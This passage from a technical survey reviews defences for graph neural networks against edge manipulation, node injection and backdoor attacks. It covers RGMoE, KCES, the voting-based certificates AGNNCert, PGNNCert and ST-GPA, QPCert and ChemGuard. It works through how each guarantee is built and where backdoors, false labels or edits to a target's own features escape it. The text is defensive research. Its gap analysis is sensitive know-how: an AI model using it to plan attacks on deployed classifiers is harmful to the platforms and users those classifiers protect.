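Mafi and colleagues did not test RGMoE, but their results on other models suggest how it might fare. RGMoE's experts all use the same links, so the graph's part of the attack is the same for each of them. Relying on different neighbours helps little when every neighbour has shifted, so the experts could differ only in $w_1$. On Pubmed and Cora ML, changes computed for a GCN did about as much damage to four other architectures as to the GCN, which suggests that models trained on the same data share nearly the same $w_1$. On graphs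 with 0-or-1 features, the other architectures suffered 21% to 69% of the damage done to the GCN. The variety among RGMoE's experts might therefore give it some protection on Cora and very little on Pubmed.

SepAT, a partial defence, trains a GCN to keep its output steady when the features move along the worst direction. It raised accuracy under SepAttack from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on Pubmed. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points on Cora and 2.2 points on Pubmed. SepAT covers a single direction, and Mafi and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who picks another one.

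### Later work and other general defences

RGMoE dates from October 2025. By early December 2026 it seemed to have no revised version, conference publication or independent replication. Dai's list of papers omits RGMoE, but the list has no entries for 2026, so the omission is weak evidence about whether a conference has accepted it.

Nobody else seems to have published a defence tested against all three attacks. Some recent defences sound as broad from their names or descriptions but cover only backdoors, such as CoGBD in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*. In *A2GBD*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an "attack-agnostic" defence that needs no prior knowledge of the attacker's strategy, but by "attack-agnostic" they mean that it handles different kinds of backdoor trigger.

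A defence called KCES is general in another way, because it cleans the graph before training and so works with almost any GNN. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, start from a measure of complexity that appears in an upper bound on a GNN's test error:

$$\text{GKC} = \frac{2\,y^{\top} H^{-1} y}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes, $H$ records how similar each pair of nodes is after averaging over neighbours, and $y$ holds the labels. The measure is high when nodes that look alike have different labels. KCES replaces the labels with clusters it finds automatically, scores each edge by how much removing it changes the measure, and deletes the highest-scoring edges. The score doesn't depend on whether the measure rises or falls, so an edge the model needs can score as high as a false one. Jia and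 colleagues rely on their finding that attacks tend to add high-scoring edges.

KCES targets edge manipulation, not backdoors. Because it only preprocesses the graph, a defender could run it before training RGMoE, which might help on Cora, where RGMoE is weakest against false edges. But KCES might also delete real edges that let RGMoE's experts rely on different neighbours. Nobody seems to have tested the combination.

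## AGNNCert and PGNNCert: guarantees from splitting the graph and voting

The evidence for every defence described so far, including RGMoE, comes from tests against particular attacks. A better attack can overturn such results, as happened to GNNGuard and SoftMedian. A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same under every change within a stated budget, whatever the attacker knows about the defence, so a better attack within that budget cannot overturn it. Bahi describes such guarantees as sought after in fraud detection and security, where opponents keep adapting, but still limited.

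AGNNCert certifies predictions against changes at test time, and PGNNCert certifies them against changes to the training graph. Both papers claim protection against "arbitrary perturbations", meaning any mixture of changes to edges, nodes and features. Neither certificate covers a complete backdoor attack, although a backdoor seems to fit that description.

### What a certificate promises

Certificates give a lower limit on a model's worst-case accuracy, whereas an attack gives only an upper limit. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that are both classified correctly and certified at a given budget. If it is 50%, the model's accuracy is at least 50% under any attack within that budget. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and it falls as the budget grows.

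A certificate shows only that a label won't change, and the label may still be wrong. An MLP baseline, for instance, has a perfect certificate against false edges because it ignores edges. A certificate against false edges is therefore useful only if its certified accuracy is higher than an MLP's ordinary accuracy.

A deterministic certificate follows from an exact calculation and holds with certainty, while a probabilistic one relies on random samples and so has a small chance of being wrong.

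Earlier certificates for node injection are probabilistic because they use randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the graph. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024), Lai, Pan and colleagues used 100,000 copies and, in one setting, deleted each edge with probability 0.9 and each node with probability 0.8. They made the worst-case assumption that a single message from an injected node is enough to change a prediction. A message over a direct link gets through in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of copies, so if five injected nodes link to a target, at least one message gets through in 9.6% of copies. No label's share of the votes can then move by more than 9.6 points, so a label that leads by more than 19.2 points stays ahead (longer paths through other nodes raise these figures slightly). The guarantee holds with 99% confidence,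 but it covers only attacks made at test time and assumes that each injected node has at most six links on Cora-ML or four on Citeseer.

Lai and colleagues' main advance was to certify many nodes together. Earlier certificates checked each node separately, as if the attacker could use the whole budget on each one, but the attacker has to produce a single graph that causes all the targets to be misclassified at once. With 140 injected nodes on Citeseer, certifying the nodes together raised the share of certified targets from 0% to 81.2%.

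### How voting produces a guarantee

Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, replaced the random copies with a fixed division of the graph, which makes the guarantee deterministic. In its simplest version, the method has four steps:

1. Assign each edge to one of $T$ subgraphs. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes and their features.
2. Run the GNN on each subgraph and record the label it gives to the target node as one vote.
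3. Return the label with the most votes.
4. Calculate from the vote counts how many votes an attacker would have to alter to change the result.

Step 1 uses a hash function to assign each edge to a subgraph. The function turns the identifiers of the edge's two nodes into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same edge, and the remainder after dividing by $T$ determines the subgraph. An edge's place therefore depends only on the edge itself, so a false edge changes one subgraph and leaves the others as they were. The GNN gives the same output for the same input, so the other subgraphs' votes also stay the same. If the defender instead assigned the edges to subgraphs in turn, one false edge near the start of the list would shift all the later ones, and every subgraph could change.

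Suppose the winning label $a$ has $c_a$ votes and the runner-up $b$ has $c_b$. If the attacker alters $m$ votes, the winner keeps at least $c_a - m$, and no other label can have more than $c_b + m$. Each altered vote closes the gap by at most two, so the result is safe as long as

$$m \le M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_a - c_b - \mathbb{1}[a > b]}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The last term deals with ties, which go to the label with the lower number. It is 1 if the winner has the higher number and 0 otherwise.

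For example, suppose a platform divides its graph into 53 subgraphs, and an account gets 41 votes for "fake" and 12 for "genuine". The gap is 29, so $M$ is 14. If an attacker changes 14 votes from "fake" to "genuine", the vote is 27 to 26 and the account is still classified as fake. Changing a fifteenth vote makes it 26 to 27, and the account is classified as genuine.

The argument also works in reverse, which matters because the platform may have only a graph that somebody has already attacked. If the count on that graph is 41 to 12 and the attacker altered at most 14 votes, the label was the same before the attack.

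The number of subgraphs limits the guarantee, because $M$ is at most $T/2$ even if all $T$ votes agree. More subgraphs allow a larger guarantee, but each one then contains fewer edges, which gives the GNN less information and tends to lower its accuracy.

### Edge-centric and node-centric division

The steps above describe edge-centric division, which Li and Wang adapted from GNNCert, an earlier certificate for models that label whole graphs. This division works well against false edges because each one alters at most one vote. An injected node can alter several. It appears in every subgraph but can affect other nodes only in the subgraphs where it has edges. If it has 20 edges, the hash can spread them over 20 subgraphs, so the attacker may alter 20 votes with one new account. That is more than 14, so the guarantee in the example no longer holds.

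The label might not change. Only one of the 20 edges can lead directly to the target, and the others can influence it only through intermediate nodes whose edges are in the same subgraph. The proof still counts all 20. Random overlap wouldn't reduce the number of affected subgraphs much either, since 20 edges assigned at random to 53 subgraphs would land in about 17 different ones on average.

With node-centric division, an injected node can affect only one vote, however many edges it has. Putting each node in only one subgraph would not work, because the target would then get only one vote. If every subgraph instead kept all nodes but only the edges that touch its own group of nodes, an injected node would still have edges in its neighbours' subgraphs and could send messages along them, so it could affect several votes.

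Li and Wang's solution is to split each edge into two directed edges, one for messages each way. The hash of the sender alone decides where a directed edge goes, so all of a node's outgoing messages are in one subgraph. Suppose an attacker links a new account N to accounts A, B and C, and the hash assigns A to subgraph 1, N and B to subgraph 2, and C to subgraph 3:

| Subgraph | Messages that involve N | Can N influence other accounts? |
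|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to N | No |
| 2 | N to A, N to B, N to C, B to N | Yes |
| 3 | C to N | No |

In subgraphs 1 and 3, N receives messages but can't send any, so the votes on all the other accounts stay the same. Another 17 edges would add outgoing messages to subgraph 2 and incoming messages to the other subgraphs. The injected node with 20 edges therefore changes at most one of the 53 votes on any other account, so the account with 41 votes against 12 can withstand 14 such nodes.

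Under this scheme, a false edge between two existing nodes changes at most two subgraphs, one for each direction, but it alters at most one vote on any given target. If the two nodes belong to different subgraphs, the receiving node in each changed subgraph has no outgoing edges there, so only the vote on that node can change. If they belong to the same subgraph, only that subgraph changes.

### AGNNCert: attacks at test time

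Li and Wang tested AGNNCert on the citation networks Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed, on Amazon-C (a network of products that customers buy together) and on four collections of small graphs. They trained one GNN on both the original graph and its subgraphs so that its training included inputs with few edges. They report a certified node accuracy of about 70% at a perturbation size of 200 with either form of division. Under edge-centric division, the perturbation size is the number of edges the attacker adds or deletes, including those of injected and deleted nodes, plus the number of edges of nodes with altered features. Under node-centric division, it is the number of altered nodes, regardless of how many edges they have. For models that label whole graphs, certified accuracy was about 60% at a perturbation size of 10.

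The 70% figure can't apply to every dataset, because certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and a GCN with AGNNCert had a clean accuracy of 65% to 67% on Citeseer.

The number of subgraphs used for this result is also unclear. The paper gives a default of 30 for labelling nodes and 300 for labelling whole graphs, but these figures look swapped. With 30 subgraphs, no prediction could withstand more than 15 altered votes. The running times also suggest a swap, since AGNNCert took hundreds of times as long as a plain GCN to label nodes, but only about 15 to 35 times as long to label whole graphs. Even 300 subgraphs would be too few for a perturbation size of 200, which requires at least 400.

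Using so many subgraphs makes the result less impressive, because most of a typical node's votes then ignore its neighbours. A node in Cora-ML has 5.6 neighbours on average. If a node with six neighbours votes in 400 subgraphs, it receives messages in at most six of them. In the other 394, the GNN uses only the node's own features. Because the model and the features are the same each time, these votes are identical, and they decide the result. For such a node, AGNNCert is about as hard to mislead with false edges as an MLP, because both classify the node from its own features. The paper doesn't compare AGNNCert with an MLP, so it is unclear how much of the certified accuracy depends on the graph.

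Li and Wang also compared AGNNCert with node-aware bi-smoothing, the probabilistic method that Lai and colleagues built on, allowing each injected node five edges. Edge-centric AGNNCert certified about as many nodes as bi-smoothing, and node-centric AGNNCert certified many more. AGNNCert was also much faster. Testing on Pubmed took 0.02 seconds with a plain GCN, 45 seconds with edge-centric AGNNCert, and nearly 17 hours with bi-smoothing, which needs tens of thousands of random graphs.

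Training and testing generally take about $T$ times as much computation as the underlying GNN alone. Li and Wang measured this on a network of 2.4 million Amazon products with 80 subgraphs. The time for one round of training rose from 3.2 to 287 seconds and for testing from 1.1 to 107 seconds, while accuracy fell from 72% to 68%. AGNNCert could certify some predictions there against up to 50 changes, although its formula requires at least 100 subgraphs to certify against 50.

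### PGNNCert: attacks on the training graph

AGNNCert uses one trained model for all the votes, so an attacker who corrupts that model can affect every vote. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a separate classifier on each subgraph. At test time, it divides the graph in the same way, and each classifier votes on its own subgraph. The basic idea comes from Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides training images among many image classifiers.

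Under edge-centric division, an attacker who adds a false edge to the training graph changes only one subgraph, so only one classifier can end up with different weights. This requires training to be exactly repeatable, including the random starting weights. The rest of the argument is the same as before, with altered classifiers in place of altered subgraphs. With 41 votes against 12, the label stays the same as long as the attack affects no more than 14 classifiers.

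Node-centric division again limits an injected node to one vote, but a false edge added during training can change two. Each direction of the edge can change what a different classifier learns, whereas at test time the edge can alter the vote on a given target in only one subgraph. A guarantee that covers 25 injected nodes during training therefore covers only 12 false edges.

The default is 50 subgraphs for labelling nodes and 60 for labelling whole graphs. Li and colleagues report that PGNNCert can then withstand up to 25 changes for nodes and 30 for graphs, the most that these numbers of subgraphs allow. A node gets such a large guarantee only if all or nearly all classifiers agree on its label. On Cora-ML with 60 subgraphs, certified accuracy was 58.8% at a perturbation size of 25, compared with a clean accuracy of 67.5%.

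They also tried the poisoning attack Metattack with more changes than the guarantee covers. After 40 changes to edges and nodes on Cora-ML, accuracy was still 66.1%. This is only weak evidence that the defence can withstand more than it guarantees, because Metattack was not designed to defeat a vote among many classifiers.

Both methods cost a few points of clean accuracy at most when the underlying model is a GCN that labels nodes:

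| Dataset | Plain GCN | AGNNCert, edge-centric | AGNNCert, node-centric | PGNNCert, edge-centric | PGNNCert, node-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 73% | 70% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Citeseer | 66% | 65% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Pubmed | 86% | 81% | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| Amazon-C | 81% | 76% | 76% | 81% | 81% |

The loss can be larger for whole graphs. On AIDS, a collection of molecules, edge-centric PGNNCert lowered accuracy from 99% to 88%.

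With 50 subgraphs, PGNNCert takes about 50 times as much computation as training one GNN, although the classifiers can train in parallel. Against injected training nodes with five edges each, node-centric PGNNCert certified more nodes than the probabilistic methods, while the edge-centric version certified fewer than one form of bi-smoothing. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that PGNNCert's certified accuracy against false edges was below the accuracy of an MLP, which doesn't use edges and so isn't affected by false ones.

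### The target's own features

The phrase "arbitrary perturbations" covers changes to node features, but the proofs don't account for changes to the target's own features. They show only that a node without outgoing messages can't influence other nodes. The target's features are present in every subgraph and affect every vote, so a fake account that edits its own profile may change all 53 votes, even if it has only two links.

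Li and Wang's main example is a fake user who changes a profile, adds connections and creates new accounts to avoid detection. AGNNCert covers the connections and the new accounts, but not the profile of the account being classified. Most of the votes that protect a node against false edges are based on the node's own features, so an attacker who controls those features can change all of these votes at once.

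Gosch and colleagues raise a similar objection to PGNNCert. They argue that its guarantee for features works only when the task is to label whole graphs, because every node is in every subgraph. For example, a labelled training node with altered features can affect all the classifiers.

### Do the guarantees cover a backdoor?

A dirty-label backdoor combines the first three parts in the table below, and each certificate covers only one of them. The last row applies to feature triggers such as SPEAR's.

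| Part of the attack | AGNNCert | PGNNCert |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger nodes and their edges in the training graph | Not covered | Covered within the budget |
| False labels on poisoned training nodes | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trigger node attached to the target at test time | Covered within the budget, for the model as trained | Not covered |
| Trigger written into the target's own features at test time | Not covered | Not covered |

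AGNNCert's threat model covers only attacks at test time, but its proof applies to any fixed model, including a backdoored one. For example, the backdoored classifier from the first section multiplies the trigger feature by −8. Under node-centric division into 53 subgraphs, a trigger node can send a message to the fake account in only one of them. If the account has no other neighbours there, its score is 1 − 8 × 1/2 = −3, a vote for "genuine". In the other 52 subgraphs, the trigger has no influence and the account gets a vote for "fake", so the backdoor changes only one vote.

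The false labels may do damage even without the trigger. AGNNCert trains on subgraphs as well as the full graph, and a poisoned node keeps its false label in all of them, although its trigger can affect it in only a few. In most subgraphs, the model trains on an ordinary fake account labelled "genuine". If it learns from these examples, it may classify other fake accounts less reliably, and the vote might be 30 to 23 instead of 52 to 1. The guarantee would then cover only three altered votes. Li and Wang acknowledge that a poisoned or backdoored model could narrow the voting margin like this, and leave the problem to future work. Experiments described later test both AGNNCert and PGNNCert as backdoor defences.

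AGNNCert also can't show that a backdoored model gives the same label as a clean model would. It compares one model's predictions on two versions of a graph. If false training labels have already made the model classify a fake account as genuine, AGNNCert can certify that wrong label.

PGNNCert compares a model trained on clean data with one trained on poisoned data, but it assumes that the attacker can change edges, nodes and features but not labels, and that injected nodes cannot be labelled training nodes. PGNNCert divides only the edges among its classifiers, so each one trains on all the labels. A single false label can therefore change the weights of all 53 classifiers in the example, more than the 14 that the vote can withstand. The proof then no longer applies, although one false label would probably change few votes.

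A clean-label backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. If its triggers are extra nodes, PGNNCert covers the changes to the training graph. But PGNNCert's theorem assumes that the two models classify the same test graph, and a backdoor attacker also adds a trigger to that graph.

The voting argument could be extended to give a guarantee that covers both steps, though neither paper states or tests one. A vote can change only if its classifier changes or if the target's subgraph changes in a way that affects the target. Under node-centric division, ten trigger nodes in the training graph and one at test time would alter at most 11 votes, so the account with 41 votes against 12 would keep its label.

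The budget would still be too small for most published attacks. Zhang, Ma and Dai poisoned 100 nodes when they tested clean-label backdoors on Pubmed. Even one trigger node for each would make 100 changes, four times as many as PGNNCert can cover with 50 subgraphs. Covering them would take at least 200 classifiers, plus a few more for the trigger at test time. Pubmed has about 4.5 neighbours per node, so nearly all of those classifiers would have to label a given node without any of its neighbours.

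Probabilistic certificates don't solve the problem either. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested their attack, ABARC, against randomised smoothing in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*. ABARC hides its trigger in node features and had an attack success rate above 94%. If the trigger is in the target's own features, deleting random edges, as the node-injection certificates do, leaves it intact.

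## ST-GPA: why guarantees for training data are hard on sparse graphs

A vote among more classifiers can withstand more changes to the training data, but each classifier then has less of the graph to learn from. In the 2026 paper that compared PGNNCert with an MLP, Gosch and colleagues also measured how quickly this lowers accuracy. To reduce the loss, they proposed ST-GPA (deep Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation), which adds artificial labels and edges before each classifier trains. Its guarantees cover false edges and, unlike PGNNCert's, false labels.

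### Too few labels and edges to divide

Voting works well for images because image datasets are large. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. When these are divided into 1,000 partitions, one per classifier, each classifier gets only about 50 images, but the vote still has a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 false labels. As with PGNNCert, the guarantee can cover at most half as many changes as there are partitions.

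Graph datasets have far fewer labels. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes in seven classes. If 40% of the nodes have labels and we divide these among 281 partitions, each partition gets about four labelled nodes, which is fewer than the number of classes. Accuracy drops sharply even with far fewer partitions. A vote among GCNs is close to 40% accurate with 80 partitions and just over 20% accurate with 100, compared with about 79% for one GCN trained on all the data.

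Dividing the graph also leaves each partition with few edges. The graph has 7,981 edges, so each of 50 partitions gets about 160. These can touch at most 320 nodes, which leaves nearly 90% of the nodes without a neighbour. A GCN with no edges predicts each label from the node's own features, exactly as an MLP does. In tests by Gosch and colleagues, the vote's accuracy fell below an MLP's at about 30 partitions. A vote among 30 partitions can withstand at most 15 changes, so simply dividing this graph gives no useful guarantee against more than about 15 false edges.

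### The MLP baseline

Gosch and colleagues count a certificate against false edges as useful only where its certified accuracy is above the ordinary accuracy of an MLP, which false edges can't affect.

This leaves little room for improvement on some datasets, as their figures for models trained on undivided graphs show. (APPNP is a GNN that first makes a prediction from each node's own features and then spreads the predictions along the edges.)

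| Dataset | MLP | GCN | GAT | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 77.0% | 85.1% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 75.8% | 83.4% |
| Pubmed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 79.0% | 87.5% |

On Citeseer, the MLP is more accurate than an undefended GCN, even with no attack.

Gosch and colleagues tested PGNNCert by running its published code on its original data splits, using node-centric division. They used 60 subgraphs because the code ran out of memory with more. They present the results as curves without exact figures, and report that PGNNCert scored below the MLP on every dataset. Li and colleagues' published results for PGNNCert with a GCN support this for two datasets. Clean accuracy was 68% on Cora-ML and 67% on Citeseer, both below the MLP figures in the table, and certified accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy.

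The Pubmed figures are inconsistent. PGNNCert's clean accuracy is 83% to 85%, well above the MLP's 73.1% in the table, so the MLP in the direct comparison must have scored higher than 73.1%. A stronger MLP is plausible, because nearly all of PGNNCert's votes use no edges (with 50 subgraphs, a Pubmed node has on average about 0.09 neighbours in each) and PGNNCert still reaches about 85%. The MLP in the table has only eight hidden units. If a larger one scored 85%, the threshold for useful guarantees on Pubmed would be much higher than 73.1%, and higher than the accuracy of the GCN in the table.

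Li and colleagues compared PGNNCert with other certificates but not with an MLP, and do not seem to have published a reply. PGNNCert also covers injected nodes, but these can't affect an MLP either, because PGNNCert's threat model rules out injected nodes with training labels and an MLP learns only from labelled nodes.

### Filling in the missing labels

ST-GPA's guarantee against false labels starts by dividing the labels. A hash of each labelled node's features determines its partition, and every partition keeps all the nodes, features and edges. Each partition then goes through three steps:

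1. Spread the few available labels along the edges and add the most confident results as pseudo-labels (labels that a model has guessed).
2. Train a GNN on the real labels and pseudo-labels, and add its most confident predictions as further pseudo-labels.
3. Train the final GNN on all of these labels.

The final GNNs vote, and the vote counts give the guarantee in the same way as for PGNNCert.

Step 1 uses label propagation, an older method that involves no training. It gives each node a score for every class and updates all the scores repeatedly:

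$$S^{(i+1)} = \alpha\,D^{-1/2}A\,D^{-1/2}\,S^{(i)} + (1-\alpha)\,Y$$

Here $S^{(i)}$ holds the scores after $i$ rounds, and $Y$ has a 1 for each known label and zeros elsewhere. $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ holds the neighbour counts, this time excluding the node itself. The number $\alpha$, set to 0.9, controls how much of a score comes from neighbours.

For example, suppose four accounts form a chain, and we know only that the first is fake and the last is genuine. The second account's scores settle at 0.25 for "fake" and 0.19 for "genuine", and the third's are the reverse, so each gets the label of the known account closer to it.

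Gosch and colleagues add 50 pseudo-labels per class in each of the first two steps. With Cora-ML split into 80 partitions, each starts with about ten real labels, and the first step can add as many as 350 pseudo-labels. Label propagation works best as the first step because ten labels are too few to train a GNN well.

A false label can lead to many wrong pseudo-labels, but they all stay in the same partition, so the false label still changes at most one vote. ST-GPA can therefore add a lot of artificial data without weakening the proof.

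### Filling in the missing edges

For its guarantee against false edges, ST-GPA divides the edges into partitions and gives every partition all the labels. It trains a GNN on each partition to predict a class for every node. It then adds pseudo-edges between pairs of nodes that the GNN most confidently puts in the same class, and trains a second GNN on the enlarged graph.

Checking every possible pair would take too long, since Cora-ML has almost four million. ST-GPA sorts the nodes of each predicted class by confidence, so the best pair in a class is its top two nodes. Each choice then adds only one or two new candidates for the next best pair, so the search never has to list every pair.

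In most tests, each partition had up to 20 times as many pseudo-edges as the whole original graph had edges. When Cora-ML is split into 800 partitions, each has about ten real edges and up to 160,000 pseudo-edges. The second GNN therefore learns almost entirely from connections that the first inferred from features and labels.

This makes a plain MLP a weak comparison. A model could ignore the original edges, infer its own from features and labels, and train on those, and it would be as immune to false edges as an MLP. With ten real edges per partition, ST-GPA is already close to such a model. The main tests compare ST-GPA only with a plain MLP, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from the original graph and how much from the extra training steps.

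### Results for labels, edges and both

To protect against changes to both labels and edges, ST-GPA divides them among the same classifiers. It adds pseudo-edges before pseudo-labels because label propagation needs a graph. Each false label or edge can alter one vote, so the budget is the total number of both. For example, a lead of 150 votes protects against at least 74 changes, such as 30 false labels and 44 false edges.

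The table shows the number of partitions in the main tests and the most changes that each number allows. The clean accuracies are approximate and come from a comparison of three types of GNN.

| What the attacker changes | Partitions | Most changes possible | Clean accuracy with ST-GPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 80 or 500 | 40 or 250 | 80% |
| Edges | 800 | 400 | 76% |
| Both | 250 | 125 in total | 67% |

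ST-GPA also raised certified accuracy well above what the same vote achieved without pseudo-labels or pseudo-edges. The gain was largest for labels. Certified accuracy rose from 20% to over 70% on Cora-ML with 40 partitions and NodeFormer, a newer type of model that lets distant nodes exchange information.

The useful range is narrower for edges. On Cora-ML, clean accuracy is 76% and an MLP scores 74%, so the guarantee is worth having only while certified accuracy stays above 74%.

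The joint guarantee is the weakest. The smaller graphs have so few labels and edges that they allow only about ten partitions, and Gosch and colleagues found hardly any usable certified accuracy on them against even one false label or edge. The guarantee works better on Pubmed, which has about seven times as many nodes as Cora. But a vote among MLPs, which ignore edges, would also resist false labels if each MLP were trained on a separate share of the labels, and false edges could not affect it. The joint results don't include this comparison.

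ST-GPA can be compared directly with LabelCert, an earlier certificate for false labels, which Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues introduced in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. LabelCert works out exactly how false labels can affect a network, but the result holds only for infinitely wide networks, and the calculation is practical only for very few labels. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, certified accuracy against changes to 5% of the labels was 66.5% for ST-GPA and 68.7% for LabelCert. Against changes to 10%, it was 36.2% for ST-GPA and 32.6% for LabelCert. The 5% comparison is inconclusive because ST-GPA's result had a standard deviation of 17.8 points. It also covers changes to only one or two labels, since there were only 20 to 40 in total.

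### Where ST-GPA stops working

Both label propagation and the pseudo-edges rely on homophily. On artificial graphs, ST-GPA began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well above 70%. In Cora, 81% of edges join nodes of the same class. In a payment network where fraudsters mostly deal with honest customers, label propagation would spread the "fraudster" label to those customers.

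The edge guarantee is hard to scale to large graphs. On OGB-Arxiv, ST-GPA took 68 seconds per partition when it added as many pseudo-edges as the graph had real ones, or about 15 hours for 800 partitions trained one after another. In the setting with 20 times as many pseudo-edges as real ones, each partition would have 23 million pseudo-edges. Gosch and colleagues conclude that the edge guarantee does not scale to OGB-Arxiv. The label guarantee does scale to this graph, taking 41 seconds per partition.

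Of the three attacks in this report, the joint guarantee covers only edge manipulation that happens before training. It also covers false labels, which are one part of a dirty-label backdoor. The proof assumes that the attacker adds no nodes and changes no features, so the guarantee does not cover trigger nodes, feature triggers or anything the attacker adds after training.

The pseudo-edges would make it difficult to extend the proof to node injection. In PGNNCert, an injected node can't influence other nodes in a subgraph where it has no outgoing edges. In ST-GPA, an attacker could choose the injected node's features so that every first-stage GNN is very confident about its class. The node would then receive pseudo-edges in every partition and could influence all the votes.

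Gosch and colleagues also tried an actual poisoning attack, using false edges designed to mislead a single GCN. The attack did little damage to a vote among 800 classifiers, but it was not adaptive. They note that nobody has yet found a practical way to design an adaptive attack against this kind of vote, so the true robustness may be anywhere between the guarantee and this result.

### QPCert: a guarantee for changed features

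An earlier certificate covers feature changes, including backdoors that alter the features of the node being classified. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, call it QPCert. Its coverage hardly overlaps with ST-GPA's:

| Change | ST-GPA, joint version | QPCert |
|---|---|---|
| Edges between existing nodes, before training | Covered within the budget | Not covered |
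| False training labels | Covered within the budget | Not covered |
| Injected nodes | Not covered | Not covered |
| Features of existing nodes, before training | Not covered | Covered within the budget |
| Features of the node being classified, after training | Not covered | Covered within the budget |

Neither certificate covers backdoors such as UGBA, whose triggers are extra nodes. QPCert would cover a feature trigger like SPEAR's only if the attacker left the labels alone and kept the feature changes small enough.

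QPCert does not use a vote. It calculates how far an attacker could move the result of training itself, which is normally too complicated to analyse. The calculation becomes manageable for an infinitely wide network with a suitable loss, because training then gives the same classifier as a support vector machine, a simpler and well-understood model. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, its score for a test node $t$ is

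$$p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

where $m$ is the number of labelled nodes, $y_i$ is the label of node $i$, and training sets the weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a fixed maximum. The kernel value $Q_{ti}$ measures how similarly the network's outputs for nodes $t$ and $i$ respond to small changes in its weights. It depends on the features of both nodes and, in a GNN, on those of their neighbours.

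The attacker can influence the score only by changing features, which changes the kernel values. QPCert works in three steps:

1. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each $Q_{ij}$ can take if the attacker moves the features of every node under attack by at most a distance $\delta$.
2. Replace the training process with the mathematical conditions that the final weights $\alpha_i$ must satisfy.
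3. Search for the kernel values and weights within these limits that push the score furthest towards the other class. If its sign still can't change, the prediction is safe.

For example, if there is one labelled account of each class, with kernel values of 3 and 1 and both weights fixed at 1, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. If the attacker can move each kernel value by up to 0.8, the worst score is 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4, and the label is safe. If the attacker can move each by up to 1.2, the worst score is 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4, so QPCert can't certify it. The real search also lets the weights change, as they would if the model trained on the altered features.

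The limits in step 1 treat each kernel value separately, but one change to a node's features affects many of them at once, so the search may consider combinations that no attacker could produce. The guarantee is still valid, but weaker than it could be. In tests against an actual attack, the gap between what QPCert could prove and what the attack achieved was small for small $\delta$ and grew as $\delta$ increased.

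The tests used two-class versions of Cora-ML and the Wikipedia network WikiCS, with 10 labelled nodes per class, and the full Cora-ML, with 20 per class. Even when the attacker could alter every labelled node, all the GNNs had higher certified accuracy than an MLP. In most cases they also did better than the MLP against backdoors in which the attacker altered some unlabelled nodes and the node being classified.

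The MLP isn't automatically immune here, because the attacker changes features rather than edges. Averaging over neighbours with unaltered features probably dilutes the changes. But on artificial graphs, adding edges raised a GCN's certified accuracy only against small feature changes and lowered it against larger ones.

The search in step 3 limits QPCert to small training sets. With $m$ labelled nodes, the search has $(m+1)^2 + 5m$ variables, of which $2m$ are yes-or-no choices that largely determine how long it takes. For 20 labelled nodes, there are 541 variables, 40 of them yes-or-no. For the 843 training labels that ST-GPA used on Cora-ML, there would be about 717,000 variables, 1,686 of them yes-or-no.

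Real networks also have finite width. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues bound the difference between a network with $h$ hidden units per layer and an infinitely wide one. The bound holds with high probability and shrinks in proportion to $\ln h/\sqrt{h}$, which is 0.61 for 32 hidden units, the size of RGMoE's experts, and 0.09 for 10,000. The guarantee is therefore exact for the support vector machine but much weaker for a GNN of ordinary size.

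## Two 2026 studies that test different kinds of defence side by side

Papers that propose a defence mostly compare it with others of the same kind. A wider comparison is more useful in an attack paper, because each defence that fails makes the attack look stronger. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025), for instance, tests Prune, outlier detection and RIGBD against five backdoors. Two attack papers from 2026 also test certified defences, but neither tests RGMoE.

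### ChemGuard: screening molecules before training

The first study is about GNNs that label whole molecules, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. A cosmetics retailer might use such a model to predict which ingredients irritate the skin. If the retailer trains it on records from many suppliers, one dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor.

Earlier backdoor attacks alter a molecule as if it were any other graph, so the result may be chemically impossible, for instance because a carbon atom has five bonds. Ordinary chemistry software would reject such a molecule before any model trained on it. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this check an explicit screening step called ChemGuard. Each record describes a molecule twice, as a line of text and as a graph. ChemGuard admits the record only if the text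 describes a valid molecule and the graph rebuilt from it has the same atoms and bonds as the submitted graph. It applies the same test to new molecules after training, and an attack counts as failed if its trigger does not pass.

Nguyen and colleagues also work out how far screening dilutes an attack. If the attacker tries to poison a share $p$ of the training data, and ChemGuard rejects most of the poisoned records but few clean ones, the ratio of poisoned to clean records falls from $p/(1-p)$ to

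$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{a}{c}$$

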